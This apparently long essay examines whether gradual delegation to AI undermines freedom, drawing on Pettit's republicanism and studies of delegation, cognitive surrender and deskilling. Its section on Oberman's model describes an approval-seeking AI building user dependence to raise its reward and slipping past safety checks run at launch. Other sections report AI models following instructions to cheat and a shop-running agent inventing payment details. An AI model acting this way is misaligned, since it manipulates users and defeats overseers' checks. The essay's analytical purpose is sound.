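Barnett's observation that each person is already far weaker than everyone else combined suggests another objection. Simpson (2017) made a version of it against Pettit in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, before Sparrow wrote. Simpson imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could overpower him, but none alone. If one master is hostile, the slave is safe only while the other two stay kind. If all three are kind, he still depends on their goodwill. But everybody who lives among other people is in this position, because their neighbours could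 always join forces against them. If that counts as domination, nobody has ever been free, and domination by a kind AI would not be a new condition.

Pettit's defenders can answer that domination is a relation between one will and another. Simpson discusses a test for this, suggested by the philosopher Niko Kolodny, which is whether an agent would succeed if it decided to interfere with you while everyone else's wishes stayed the same as far as possible. A neighbour who needed accomplices to rob you would fail if nobody would join him, but a superintelligent AI that could overpower everyone wouldn't need accomplices.

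Simpson rejects this solution, but it explains why a single AI ruler seems more threatening than a street full of neighbours. It also suggests that many AIs, each too weak to act alone, would endanger freedom less than one very powerful AI, though not by much if they were all copies with the same aims.

### Consent to being ruled

If people came under AI rule by gradually handing it decisions, they would seem to have agreed to it, and an old maxim of Roman law holds that nobody is wronged by what he consents to. Pettit answers that consenting to enter a relationship doesn't prevent domination inside it. His example is the slave contract, which had a marginal place in ancient Rome. A foreigner who badly wanted to live there might agree to become someone's slave, and from then on his master could do as he liked with him.

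In another of Pettit's examples, a man who spends too much on weekend trips abroad gives his passport to a friend and tells her to return it only at a week's notice. On Friday he begs for it and she refuses. She interferes with his plans without dominating him, because he set the terms. She would dominate him if she could keep the passport for as long as she thought best.

Both men consented, but only the traveller kept control, so delegating out of laziness could be harmless or not, depending on what people can still do afterwards. The staff of the budget office stopped reading without ever deciding to hand over the city's finances, and it is doubtful whether that counts as consent. If they had voted to stop because reading was dull, their consent would have been real, since a choice made for a poor reason is still a choice and they could easily have gone on reading. But only the staff would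 have consented, and nobody asked the residents whose libraries and taxes were at stake.

Consent under competitive pressure is less voluntary than consent from laziness. Pettit doesn't count a choice as voluntary if every alternative is unacceptable or very burdensome, and a city that would lose its tax base by refusing has no attractive alternative. Competition doesn't dominate the city, because it isn't an agent with a will. Pettit would call the problem structural, because such pressures push people into relationships in which someone else can dominate them, just as hunger pushes a worker to accept a job under a tyrannical boss. Republicans want the state to meet basic needs partly so that nobody has to take such a job, and they might support limits on competition between cities for a similar reason.

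People might also show that they consent to their city's AI by staying, since anyone who dislikes it could move to another city. Pettit thinks the freedom to leave could protect people in principle, but only if they have somewhere better to go. If every city has an AI ruler that nobody can overrule, people who move will still live under one.

If 70% of citizens voted for AI rule in a national referendum, the other 30% would not have consented, and neither would anyone born later. Pettit considers a government run by a robot without a will of its own, and warns that unless later generations can reconsider the arrangement, they will live under the will of those who set it up.

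However, nobody consents to being born in a democracy either. Pettit thinks a state can rule people who never agreed to it without dominating them, if they share equally in controlling it. *Re[Public]an Reasons*, a dissertation on republican legitimacy, also argues that political power can be legitimate without actual or hypothetical consent. Consent therefore seems neither sufficient nor strictly necessary to make AI rule compatible with freedom.

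### Power that people can withdraw

For Pettit, citizens control a state if they all have equal access to influence over it, and if this influence holds the state to constraints that everyone willing to live on equal terms can accept. The constraints must also be strong enough to pass his "tough-luck test". Suppose a resident's local library is closed. She can put this down to bad luck if the city council made the decision, had to give reasons she could challenge, and was as answerable to her as to anyone else. But if an AI closed the library and nobody could have made it do otherwise, she has reason to resent being at its mercy, even if the decision was sensible.

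A power that people can withdraw may pass this test, but only if they can withdraw it in practice. A city council could have a clear legal right to dismiss its AI but be unable to do so because nobody left knew how to pay the city's bills.

Greenblatt and Stastny want AIs in charge to accept correction from people. But if an AI accepted correction only because it wanted to, and could refuse if it changed its mind, it would still dominate people by Pettit's strict standard, which requires checks that don't depend on the powerful agent's will.

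Simpson mentions an exception in a footnote. Pettit also accepts an internal check if it disables the agent, as a phobia does. A man too terrified of heights to climb a ladder has no power to steal from your roof, even if he wants to. If developers could make an AI similarly unable to resist dismissal, it might govern without dominating anyone. Human rulers can't be built this way, so Pettit's worry about virtuous dictators doesn't settle whether an AI ruler would dominate people. But developers would first need to show that the AI really couldn't resist.

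Even an AI that could never disobey might leave most people dominated by someone else. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) gives the example of an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat for its user because that would break its rules. If this is coercion, the primary potential coercers are the people who decided how to align the AI, which is only the means. The user would need some control over those people as well as over her assistant.

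### Whether good decisions are enough

Someone who cares mainly about welfare can grant nearly all of this and still choose AI rule. Suppose an AI government would prevent 10,000 deaths a year that a human government would not. The people it saved, and their families, might not think that freedom from a power that never harmed them was worth dying for. *The Perfect Politician* (2024), a chapter on AI and democracy, suggests that if AI could secure better political outcomes, leading views in political philosophy would imply that democracy may become obsolete. A commenter under the essay *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* asks why anyone would constrain a benevolent, superintelligent overlord with rules. Fixed rules always give bad results in some cases, and people accept them mainly because they don't fully trust their governments.

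Republicans have some reason to find AI rule attractive. Many people already live under the discretion of officials, landlords or employers. A tenant whose benefits depend on a housing officer's mood might be freer if a system applied published rules to everyone. Luck points out that Pettit once wondered whether only god-like or machine-like creatures could sustain the kind of republic he wanted. An AI government might protect people from one another better than any human government has, while also having more power over them.

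Non-domination can't be all that matters, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a community that regulates its members' lives down to the smallest detail, by rules that nobody can abuse. Nobody dominates its members, but few people would want to live there. Someone might reasonably prefer to live under a kind AI that mostly left her alone.

In *AI Rule and a Fundamental Objection to Epistocracy*, Sean Donahue objects to AI rule on grounds that don't depend on the AI making mistakes. He thinks the usual objections to epistocracy, or rule by those who know best, may not apply to AI, but that AI rule would deny peoples the chance to achieve something moral together. A nation that argues its way to abolishing slavery has achieved something that it would not have achieved if a wise ruler had abolished slavery for it. Missing that chance is a real loss, though the enslaved would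 surely have preferred whichever route freed them sooner.

Pettit raises a more practical problem with justifying a government by its results. When a democracy handles a recession badly, its citizens can change the policy or the government and keep the system. If a government's only claim to rule is that it delivers good results, bad results give its subjects a reason to replace the whole regime. People who accepted an AI ruler only for its good decisions would therefore still need a way to tell when those decisions got worse, and a way to remove it.

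## Do people hand decisions over to save effort?

Pettit's traveller could hand over his passport and stay in control because he had set the terms himself. Whether people would keep such control over AI depends partly on why they delegate to it. If they mainly want to save effort, they would probably choose the easiest arrangement, even if the AI is no better than they are. If they want better results, they would probably delegate more as they come to trust an AI and less when it performs badly. If they delegate because of competition, they would probably do so even where they would rather not.

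Experiments and surveys from 2025 and 2026 provide some evidence about effort and results, but almost none about competition. People are choosier about delegating than laziness would suggest, but much less careful once an AI has given them an answer.

### Keeping the last word

In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played an online bargaining game in groups of three. Each player held chips of several colours, whose values varied between players, and they took turns offering swaps, such as seven red chips for three green ones. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of AI help. An adviser suggested a move, which the player could change or ignore. A coach commented on a move the player had drafted. A delegate chose and made the move, and the player couldn't veto it. All three used the same AI model, and players could choose on each turn whether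 to use it.

Afterwards, 44% of players said they would want the adviser if they played again, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while 21% wanted no AI. This counts against the idea that people simply minimise effort, because the delegate required the least work, while players using the adviser still had to read and judge each suggestion. Effort may have mattered a little, since the least popular helper was the coach, which made players do the work first. But most players seem to have wanted help with their thinking without giving up the decision. One who preferred the adviser wrote, "I also like that I still have full control." One who preferred the delegate wrote, "I prefer that someone else make the decision."

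That control may have cost them money. In an earlier experiment with the same game, groups without AI achieved 54% of the largest possible joint gain. Access to the delegate raised this by about 8 percentage points, compared with 3 for the coach and less than 1 for the adviser. The delegate's advantage is only suggestive, because a difference that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, or 10% after Zhu and colleagues corrected for making three comparisons. They also had no group without AI in their own experiment, so they relied on the earlier groups for comparison.

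The researchers attribute the gap to a "human filter". Players with an adviser often rewrote or ignored its suggestions and went back to cautious swaps that felt fair, such as one chip for one chip. They also had less time to consider its advice, because each turn lasted 60 seconds and the AI took more than 10 of them to respond. The delegate didn't need a player to review its decisions.

The players preferred the adviser, but they didn't knowingly give up money to keep control. The instructions deliberately left out that the AI played better than people. The stakes were also small, with an average bonus of $4.50, and people who sign up for a game may simply want to play it. A landlord renegotiating forty leases might prefer a delegate.

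People are similarly reluctant to hand over whole tasks in everyday life. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. Each person answered questions about nine of 45 scenarios, one from each of nine areas of life. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. They chose "the entire amount" in 15% of the 2,601 answers and "none" in 16%. The most common answers were "a moderate amount" and "a lot", at 26% each.

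| Area of life | How much people wanted AI to do (0 = none, 4 = everything) |
|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 |
| Communication | 2.37 |
| Learning | 2.26 |
| Household | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 |
| Workplace | 1.96 |
| Physical health | 1.95 |
| Creative work | 1.93 |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 |

In a quarter of the answers about communication, people wanted to hand over the entire task. For mental health, they wanted this in only 10% of answers, and in 32% they wanted no AI at all. The workplace ranks below travel and housework, and people wanted to hand over an entire work task in 11% of answers. This matters because an AI-run society would depend much more on what people delegate at work than on whether AI books their flights. Wheeler and colleagues also cite an earlier audit of 844 tasks in 104 American occupations, in which workers most often wanted an equal partnership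 with AI. For nearly half of the tasks, they wanted more human involvement than experts thought necessary.

These respondents were, if anything, unusually friendly to AI. About 62% had a positive attitude towards it and 88% considered themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about it, so a sample of all American adults might have wanted to hand less over to it.

Wheeler and colleagues also asked everyone who wanted some AI involvement to describe how it should work. People asked the AI to carry out the task itself in 48% of the usable answers and to help in 66%, and about a quarter of the answers included both. The researchers call this "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and the person keeps the important decisions. One respondent wanted an AI to find suitable times for an appointment but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment".

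However, people explicitly asked to review, approve or overrule the AI's work in only 9% of the answers. Perhaps the others assumed they could, or perhaps many of them wouldn't much mind losing the final say, like the council that dropped its signature rule.

### What people do when they have the choice

People don't always behave as their stated preferences suggest. In the bargaining game, only 19% of players preferred the delegate, far fewer than preferred the adviser, yet players let the delegate decide almost as often as they asked the adviser for help. When the delegate was the only help available, 65% used it for at least one offer, compared with 72% for the adviser. AI-assisted offers made up about 46% of accepted trades in games with a delegate and 50% in games with an adviser.

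In *Delegating or Doing?* (2026), Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues logged what 73 undergraduates did when they could either do a job themselves or ask an AI to do it. The students worked through sixteen small tasks in a system for managing a website, such as editing a post or deleting a user. One group had only the usual menus and forms. A second group also had a chat assistant that could do every task, but using it was optional. The researchers told a third group to rely on the assistant as much as possible.

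The third group averaged 5.7 clicks per task, compared with 10.0 for students without the assistant. But they weren't reliably faster. They took 47 seconds per task, compared with 48 for students without the assistant and 52 for those who were free to choose, and differences that small could be chance.

Students who had the assistant sent it roughly one message for every three tasks. Telling them to rely on it increased their use only modestly, and some still hardly used it. Differences between individual students accounted for about half of the variation in use, while the type of task made little difference. Students were no more reluctant to involve the assistant in deleting records than in looking them up. Message counts don't measure how carefully students worded the risky requests, but they give no sign that people automatically keep dangerous tasks for themselves.

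This is weak evidence that most students weren't lazy, because the assistant gave a lazy student little reason to use it. It saved clicks but no measurable time, and putting a request into words takes some thought. An agent that could finish an afternoon's work from one sentence would be a much better test. Students also differed widely, so an average can hide a minority who hand over nearly everything. If those people ran budget offices, their colleagues' caution wouldn't help much.

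The amount people would pay to avoid a task is another rough measure of how much they want to be rid of it. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, the median answer was $5 a month for an automated version, and 31% of answers were $0. People would pay most for help at work, where the median was about $9. These low amounts suggest that people aren't desperate to escape the effort, although they are also used to cheap software.

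### Accepting an answer without checking it

People who hesitate to delegate a whole task to an AI may still accept whatever it tells them while they work on the task. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little scrutiny. They distinguish this from cognitive offloading, in which people use a tool such as a calculator for part of a problem but keep thinking about the problem themselves.

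They tested this in three experiments with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants answered seven such questions, most of them with an AI chatbot available on the same screen. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a confident explanation either way.

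In the first experiment, 359 people answered questions in a laboratory. Those without a chatbot got 46% right. Those with one got 71% right when the chatbot was correct and 32% right when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the questions, but when they did and it was wrong, they followed its answer 80% of the time. Access to the chatbot also raised their confidence in their answers from 65 to 77 out of 100, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

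Across all the experiments, which included 1,372 people, participants followed the chatbot in 73% of the cases where they consulted it and it was wrong. They overruled it in the other 27%, answering correctly in 20% of all such cases and incorrectly in 7%.

The 73% probably overstates the chatbot's influence. People without a chatbot also got more than half of their answers wrong, and the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones that come to mind most easily, so some participants would have given the same answers anyway. Others may have checked the explanation and found it convincing, which Shaw and Nave would also count as surrender. The drop from 46% to 32% correct is a better measure of the harm the chatbot did, and is still large.

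Some of this does look like laziness. In the third experiment, with 450 people, the researchers paid half of the participants 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a $20 lottery and told them immediately whether each answer was right. This group rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the other group. People could evidently spot more errors than they usually bothered to.

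The payment came with the feedback, so they might have learned to distrust the chatbot instead of trying harder. But distrust can't explain why they also did better on the one question everybody had to answer without the chatbot, getting 64% right against 42%. They were probably thinking harder, although the feedback may also have taught them that the obvious answer was often wrong.

Even with money and feedback, participants followed the chatbot in 58% of the cases where it was wrong. Shaw and Nave therefore think that more than effort is involved, and that people feel less need to check fluent, confident answers because they treat them as authoritative. People who enjoyed hard thinking were less likely to surrender, which fits with laziness playing a part, but trust in AI was a stronger predictor. In the second experiment, which had 485 participants, those given only 30 seconds per question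 consulted the chatbot on 50% of questions, slightly less than the 54% for those with unlimited time.

Trusting the chatbot wasn't unreasonable either. Outside an experiment, nobody secretly instructs a chatbot to be wrong half the time. The problem for people who had the unreliable chatbot was that they couldn't tell which answers to trust, but in the first experiment they still averaged about 51% correct, slightly better than people without it.

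Wharton Executive Education (2026) cites these findings to tell managers that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. Three experiments with short puzzles can't support that claim. A manager deciding whether to close a branch usually has weeks to think, and colleagues who will object if the AI's reasoning is poor.

But the puzzles do resemble another part of office work, in which someone goes through a long series of small items that each come with a plausible answer. The budget office staff who signed two hundred transfers a week did this kind of work. So do users of Anthropic's coding agent, who approve nearly every action that needs their permission but are much pickier about its plans. People seem to hand over small approvals far more readily than decisions they regard as their own, and someone who approves enough small things can lose track of their combined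 effect.

### Asking an AI how to live

The experiments and surveys above mostly gave people tasks that someone else had chosen. For *Who's in Charge?*, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, the company's chatbot, during one week in December 2025. They had AI models sort the conversations, which protected users' privacy, and looked for three ways in which a conversation might leave a person less in charge of her own life:

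- *Reality distortion*: the AI could lead her to believe something false, for example by confirming that her family was plotting against her.
- *Value judgment distortion*: she let the AI decide what was right or wrong, or whether somebody was a good person.
- *Action distortion*: she let the AI make choices that ought to depend on her own values, such as what to write to a partner after a fight.

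The researchers rated each from "none" to "severe". In one severe case of action distortion, a person handed over many decisions in different areas of her life.

Severe cases were rare. Reality distortion was the most common type, at about one conversation in 1,300. The other two types were rarer but occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still produce about 76,000 severe cases of reality distortion.

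Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on health and wellness, but less than 1% of those on software development. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, however, people were least willing to hand over mental health and emotional support. Both can be true, because most people may not want an AI's guidance on their feelings while those who seek it rely on it heavily. Programmers may also delegate more than the software figure suggests, because the conversation analysis left out purely technical requests. A programmer could let Claude make every decision about an online shop without being counted.

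When people did hand over personal choices, they most often asked for complete scripts, usually for their relationships. Some repeatedly asked what message to send a romantic interest next, and Claude supplied the exact words, emojis and number of hours to wait before replying. Others asked whether to shower or eat first.

Few of these people sound lazy, since typing out a whole quarrel for an AI and asking what to say next takes more work than sending a hasty reply. Such conversations were more common among people who were in distress, had become attached to Claude or treated it as an authority. Someone who asks how to answer an ex-partner may be afraid of making things worse, or may have nobody else to ask. Fear and loneliness don't fit neatly into the categories of effort, results or competition, although a frightened person presumably also hopes that the AI will choose better than she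 would.

Users also seemed to like being told what to do, at least at first. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. But ratings were well below average when there were signs that a user had acted against her own values. Some users who had sent messages drafted by Claude came back and wrote things like "it wasn't me".

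A company that trained its AI only to please users in the moment might therefore end up encouraging them to defer. Anthropic's researchers tested one of the models that score possible replies during training and found that it neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged replies of this kind.

These patterns became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in the conversations that users rated. The researchers can't say why. People may have grown more willing to depend on Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Other companies' chatbots could have higher or lower rates, because they behave differently and attract different users.

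### Letting a machine do the cheating

People might also delegate something because they would be ashamed to do it themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied this with a game in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). Participants saw ten rolls of a die, reported a number for each, and earned that many cents. Reporting all ten honestly earned 35 cents, and reporting all sixes earned 60.

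In the first experiment, which had 597 participants, 95% of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest. The others had to leave the reporting to a machine. When they had to state exactly what it should report for each roll, about 75% asked for honest reports. This fell to about 50% when they chose example data for the machine to learn from, and to about 15% when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", which let them get the machine to cheat without telling it to lie.

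This is good evidence that moral distance changes what people ask for, but much weaker evidence that they delegate to get that distance. In the second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. Köbis and colleagues predicted that more of them would do so when they could keep their instructions vague, but about half delegated regardless of how they had to give instructions. Those who chose to delegate were about as honest as those who were required to in the first experiment, so the choice doesn't seem to have attracted mainly people who wanted to cheat.

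Later experiments had people do the dull task of reporting dice rolls themselves, and also let them delegate it to a machine by writing instructions in ordinary language. Afterwards, 74% said they would rather do it themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated. Delegating may not have saved them effort, since writing instructions may be no less work than entering ten numbers.

The finding about vague goals could matter more in companies. A chief executive who would never order her staff to break the law can easily tell an AI to raise profits and not ask how it does so. Her staff might also refuse an illegal order. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, although they would have earned more by obeying. The AI models carried out about 95% in the dice game and about 60% in a version about declaring income for tax. Those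 models, which included GPT-4, are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. But if an AI will do profitable things that employees won't, a company has a reason other than laziness to use it.

### Companies and governments

These experiments studied individuals, but organisations hold much of the power in a society. Köbis and colleagues give examples of decisions that companies have already delegated. Landlords let software set rents, and it fixed prices illegally. Its makers had advertised it as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price". Ride-hailing algorithms instructed to maximise profit prompted drivers to move elsewhere, which created artificial shortages and raised fares. Landlords presumably bought the software to earn more rather than to save effort, and once some of them did earn more, their competitors had a reason to buy it too.

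A government can give an AI a formal title without giving it much power. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, made an AI system called Diella the minister for public procurement. He promised that it would free public tenders from corruption, so he was appealing to better results rather than less work for officials. But the decree made Rama himself responsible for the system, and Diella may decide very little. In the budget office's fifth year, by contrast, the AI made the decisions while people kept the titles.

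Informal delegation is harder to see. *Who's in Charge?* notes that members of Britain's House of Commons appear to use AI to help write their speeches. This required no parliamentary vote and wouldn't appear on a list of official AI appointments. Counting how often officials change what an AI recommends would be a better way to measure how far a government has handed over its decisions.

### Which motive explains the most

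The wish for better results has the most consistent support. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, trust in the AI had the strongest link to wanting to delegate of any factor in the analysis. An extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with about half a point more desired delegation on the scale from 0 to 4. People also wanted to delegate more when they expected to save money or had already used AI for the task, and less when they worried that life would become less fulfilling. Privacy concerns had no separate link. The analysis didn't include the effort a task takes, so it can't show that trust matters more than effort.

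It does give a rough idea of what might happen as AI improves. Trust in AI averaged 3.0 out of 5, and the amount people wanted to delegate averaged 2.1 out of 4. If more trust caused more delegation at a constant rate, complete trust would raise the delegation average to about 3, which stands for "a lot" rather than "the entire amount". This estimate is crude because trust and willingness to delegate may both come from something else, such as a liking for new technology. But it suggests that people would want to keep part of many tasks even if they trusted the AI completely.

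Laziness explains how people treat an AI's answers better than it explains which tasks they hand over. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers used agents to avoid tedious work, but more said they wanted to finish faster. The experiments by Shaw and Nave suggest that people can catch more of an AI's mistakes than they usually bother to. This lack of checking may be enough to turn an adviser into a decision-maker, as it did in the budget office.

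In most of these experiments, people earned a few cents or dollars for good decisions, and higher stakes could make them either more or less willing to hand decisions over. They might check an AI more carefully if their savings depended on it, as they did when Shaw and Nave paid them. They might also hand over the decision more readily if they believed the AI was better at it. A patient who enjoys choosing her own moves in a bargaining game may still want the most accurate system to read her scan, even if she feels less in control.

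People's reluctance also partly reflects the quality of the AI they know. The agent in the bargaining game achieved about 60% of the possible gain in simulations, compared with 54% for people, so players lost little by ignoring it. Wheeler and colleagues mention an AI agent that invented payment details and sold goods below cost while running a small shop for a month in 2025. People would be sensible to refuse to let that agent manage their money, but such a refusal is weak evidence of what they would do with an agent that rarely made mistakes. None of these experiments followed people for the months or years it might take them to get used to such an agent.

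None of them tested competition properly either. In the bargaining game, all three players had access to the same kind of help, and nobody could see whether the others were using it. Players who made their own offers also did better when others used the delegate, by about 22% according to Zhu and colleagues, whereas in an arms race they would do worse. A better experiment would let players repeatedly watch a rival win at their expense by delegating. Researchers could then test whether the players still preferred the adviser. The director of the budget office faces something like that situation when the neighbouring city cuts its taxes.

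## Could people take decisions back?

People who had handed too many decisions to AI might notice and take some back. Tom Davidson relies on this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that by the time anyone sees a coup or a forceful takeover coming, it may be too late to stop, and whoever is behind it will fight any resistance. A gradual loss of influence would give people years to watch it happen. They would understand the problem much better by then, and they could use powerful AI to respond. If everyone stood to lose, they would all have a strong reason to act. He concludes that most of the work on this problem can wait.

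His opponents think each step of the handover removes some of what people would need to reverse it. If a city lays off its budget analysts, it loses the people who could have taken over from the AI. Kulveit and colleagues say the same of whole societies, where damage to the economy, the state or culture makes the other two harder to repair. One of them, replying to Davidson, added that people who would all gain from cooperating still have to agree on how to divide the gains, and often no division is clearly right. For example, two countries might both want to cut back the AI in their armies but argue for years about who should go first.

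Davidson's view also requires people to notice the loss while they can still do something about it.

### How reliance on an adviser can grow

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how people could lose control to an AI that only gives advice, even though they can always ignore it. Oberman's example is a driver who asks an assistant for directions and stops checking them because they are usually right. A year later, she follows the route turn by turn and couldn't find the way by herself, although she still chooses where to go.

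The model divides their relationship into rounds, with one message from the AI in each. It has three main quantities:

- ε (epsilon) is her reliance, meaning the share of her behaviour that follows the advice. It runs from 0 to 1.
- η (eta) is how strongly a message builds reliance. Flattering or engaging messages have a high η.
- δ (delta) is how quickly reliance fades when nothing renews it.

In each round, the driver does what the message says with probability ε, and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. So for any place she might end up:

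chance of getting there = (1 − ε) × (chance if she acts alone) + ε × (chance if she follows the message)

Her reliance then changes before the next round:

new ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here (1 − δ) × ε is the reliance that hasn't faded, and η × (1 − ε) is the reliance added by the latest message. The addition shrinks as ε approaches 1, because she has little independent behaviour left to give up. If η is 0.1 in every round and δ is 0.05, her reliance levels off at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.05), or two-thirds.

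Oberman then supposes that the AI's reward is the user's approval. In each round the AI can send the most helpful answer, which builds no reliance, or a slightly less useful message that does. That message lowers approval by c in the current round. But a reliant user second-guesses the AI less and rates the same answer higher, so each unit of reliance raises approval by α (alpha) in every later round. Approval one round from now counts γ (gamma) times as much as approval today, where γ is between 0 and 1, approval two rounds from now counts γ² times as much, and so on.

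Suppose c and η are both 0.1, α is 1, and reliance (ε) starts at 0 and never fades. A reliance-building message lowers approval by 0.1 in that round but raises ε to 0.10, which adds 0.1 to approval in every later round. Those later gains have a present value of 0.1 × γ/(1 − γ). If γ is 0.45, that is about 0.08, less than the 0.1 lost, so the AI does best by always giving the helpful answer. If γ is 0.55, the first message is worth about 0.12 and a second, which raises ε to 0.19, is worth about 0.11, so the AI does best by sending both. A third would be worth just under 0.10, so the AI then goes back to giving helpful answers. If γ is 0.9, the AI does best by sending 21 such messages, by which time the user follows its advice 89% of the time.

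In general, building reliance gives the AI more reward when γ is above c/(αη + c(1 − δ)), which is 0.5 in this case. The same AI, aiming only for approval, could therefore be harmless in short sessions but build dependence as an assistant that remembers its user for years.

### Why a safety check at launch can miss this

Suppose a safety team tests this AI on the day of its release. New users don't follow its advice yet, so ε is 0 and no single message can change what they do. The team could also check that no later message shifts behaviour by more than the current value of ε. Every message would pass, because a message can affect only the share of behaviour that follows advice. But that share could still rise from 0 to 0.89. Oberman proves that a limit on reliance at launch can't rule out a nearly total loss of control later, unless the check also accounts for how much weight the AI's reward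 gives to the future.

He measures control by what a person can guarantee for herself. In his simplest example, she chooses in each round between a hard task worth 1 to her and an easy one worth 0, and left alone she always picks the hard one. If the AI recommends the easy one, she gets 1 − ε on average, so her guarantee falls from 1 at launch to 0.11. If a kind AI recommended the hard task every time, she would still get 1, but like Pettit's slave with a gentle master, she couldn't do much if the AI changed its advice.

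Two safeguards do better than a launch check, provided that the AI can't influence them. A permanent 10% cap on reliance would keep her guarantee at 0.9 or more. Regularly wiping the relationship, so that reliance returns to 0, can remove the AI's incentive to build reliance. If η is only 0.01 and γ is 0.95, a reliance-building message in a 15-round session is worth at most 0.097 to the AI, less than the 0.1 it loses by sending it. In a 16-round session, the message is worth up to 0.102, so sending it can benefit the AI.

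Neither safeguard undoes an irreversible step. If an AI advises a city every month to sell its waterworks, and each time there is only a 10% chance that the city agrees, the chance that the city still owns them after 20 months is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

Oberman's figures aren't estimates for real assistants, because he assumed them and also assumed that reliant users are easier to please. His user is unusually passive. She can't decide to start checking again after a bad mistake, or infer from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and choose her own route. On the other hand, in his analysis of incentives the most helpful answers build no reliance, yet the driver in his example stopped checking because the directions were good. An honest adviser with no incentive to encourage reliance could produce the same habit. The user's abilities also stay the same, so wiping the relationship gives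 her back full control. Real people may get worse at things they stop doing, and Oberman says neither safeguard would prevent this.

### Whether skills fade

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations before and 22.4% after. The patients' age and sex didn't explain the drop.

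The doctors may have become used to waiting for the AI's marks. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites an earlier experiment in which people's eyes moved less across the image when AI helped them. But she notes that Budzyń and colleagues didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect how much they find.

Other things changed at the centres too. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubted that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, though they might change their habits. Healthcare in Europe's *Using AI support makes endoscopists lose skills,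 study finds* reports that even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, fewer than before they had it. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients might explain that better than a loss of unaided skill would.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). They counted colonoscopies in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

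| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 experienced, Poland | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| 6 experienced, Norway | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced, Norway | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either Norwegian group between the first period and the last. They suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect may wear off once the AI is gone. If it does, that would support Davidson, since people who could recover their skills within months could take their work back fairly easily.

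The trial could still have missed a modest loss. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period, and ordinary practice over the two years or so might have hidden some decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, which covers three years at one Japanese centre, also found no decline in unaided detection, but Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors there may also have improved with time. Their own results suggest that the AI helped the less experienced doctors find more polyps without teaching them much, as the adjusted figures show no lasting gain. AI might still be able to retrain people, but it would probably have to be designed for that.

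There is little direct evidence of skill loss in other medical work. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly showed it, the Polish one. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) reports no direct evidence for sonographers, who perform ultrasound scans. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) treats the Polish result as a warning for psychologists, but spotting a growth on a screen is very different from working out over several conversations what is troubling a patient. Budzyń and colleagues are more cautious in their reply to letters about the Polish study. They say they designed it to generate hypotheses, though they also cite research on pilots whose manual flying got worse with heavy automation.

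### From one doctor to a whole institution

All these doctors still examined patients themselves, and the AI only marked places to look. By the eighth year in the budget office, the AI does the whole job, so the analysts have nothing left to practise on. The colonoscopy studies can't show how much the analysts would forget, or how quickly they would relearn it.

An institution can also lose a skill without anyone in it getting worse. The office's twelve analysts might all stay sharp but retire over the next twenty years, replaced by people who have never had to balance a budget. But if most of the staff forget how and four people keep practising, the city still has someone who can take over and teach the rest.

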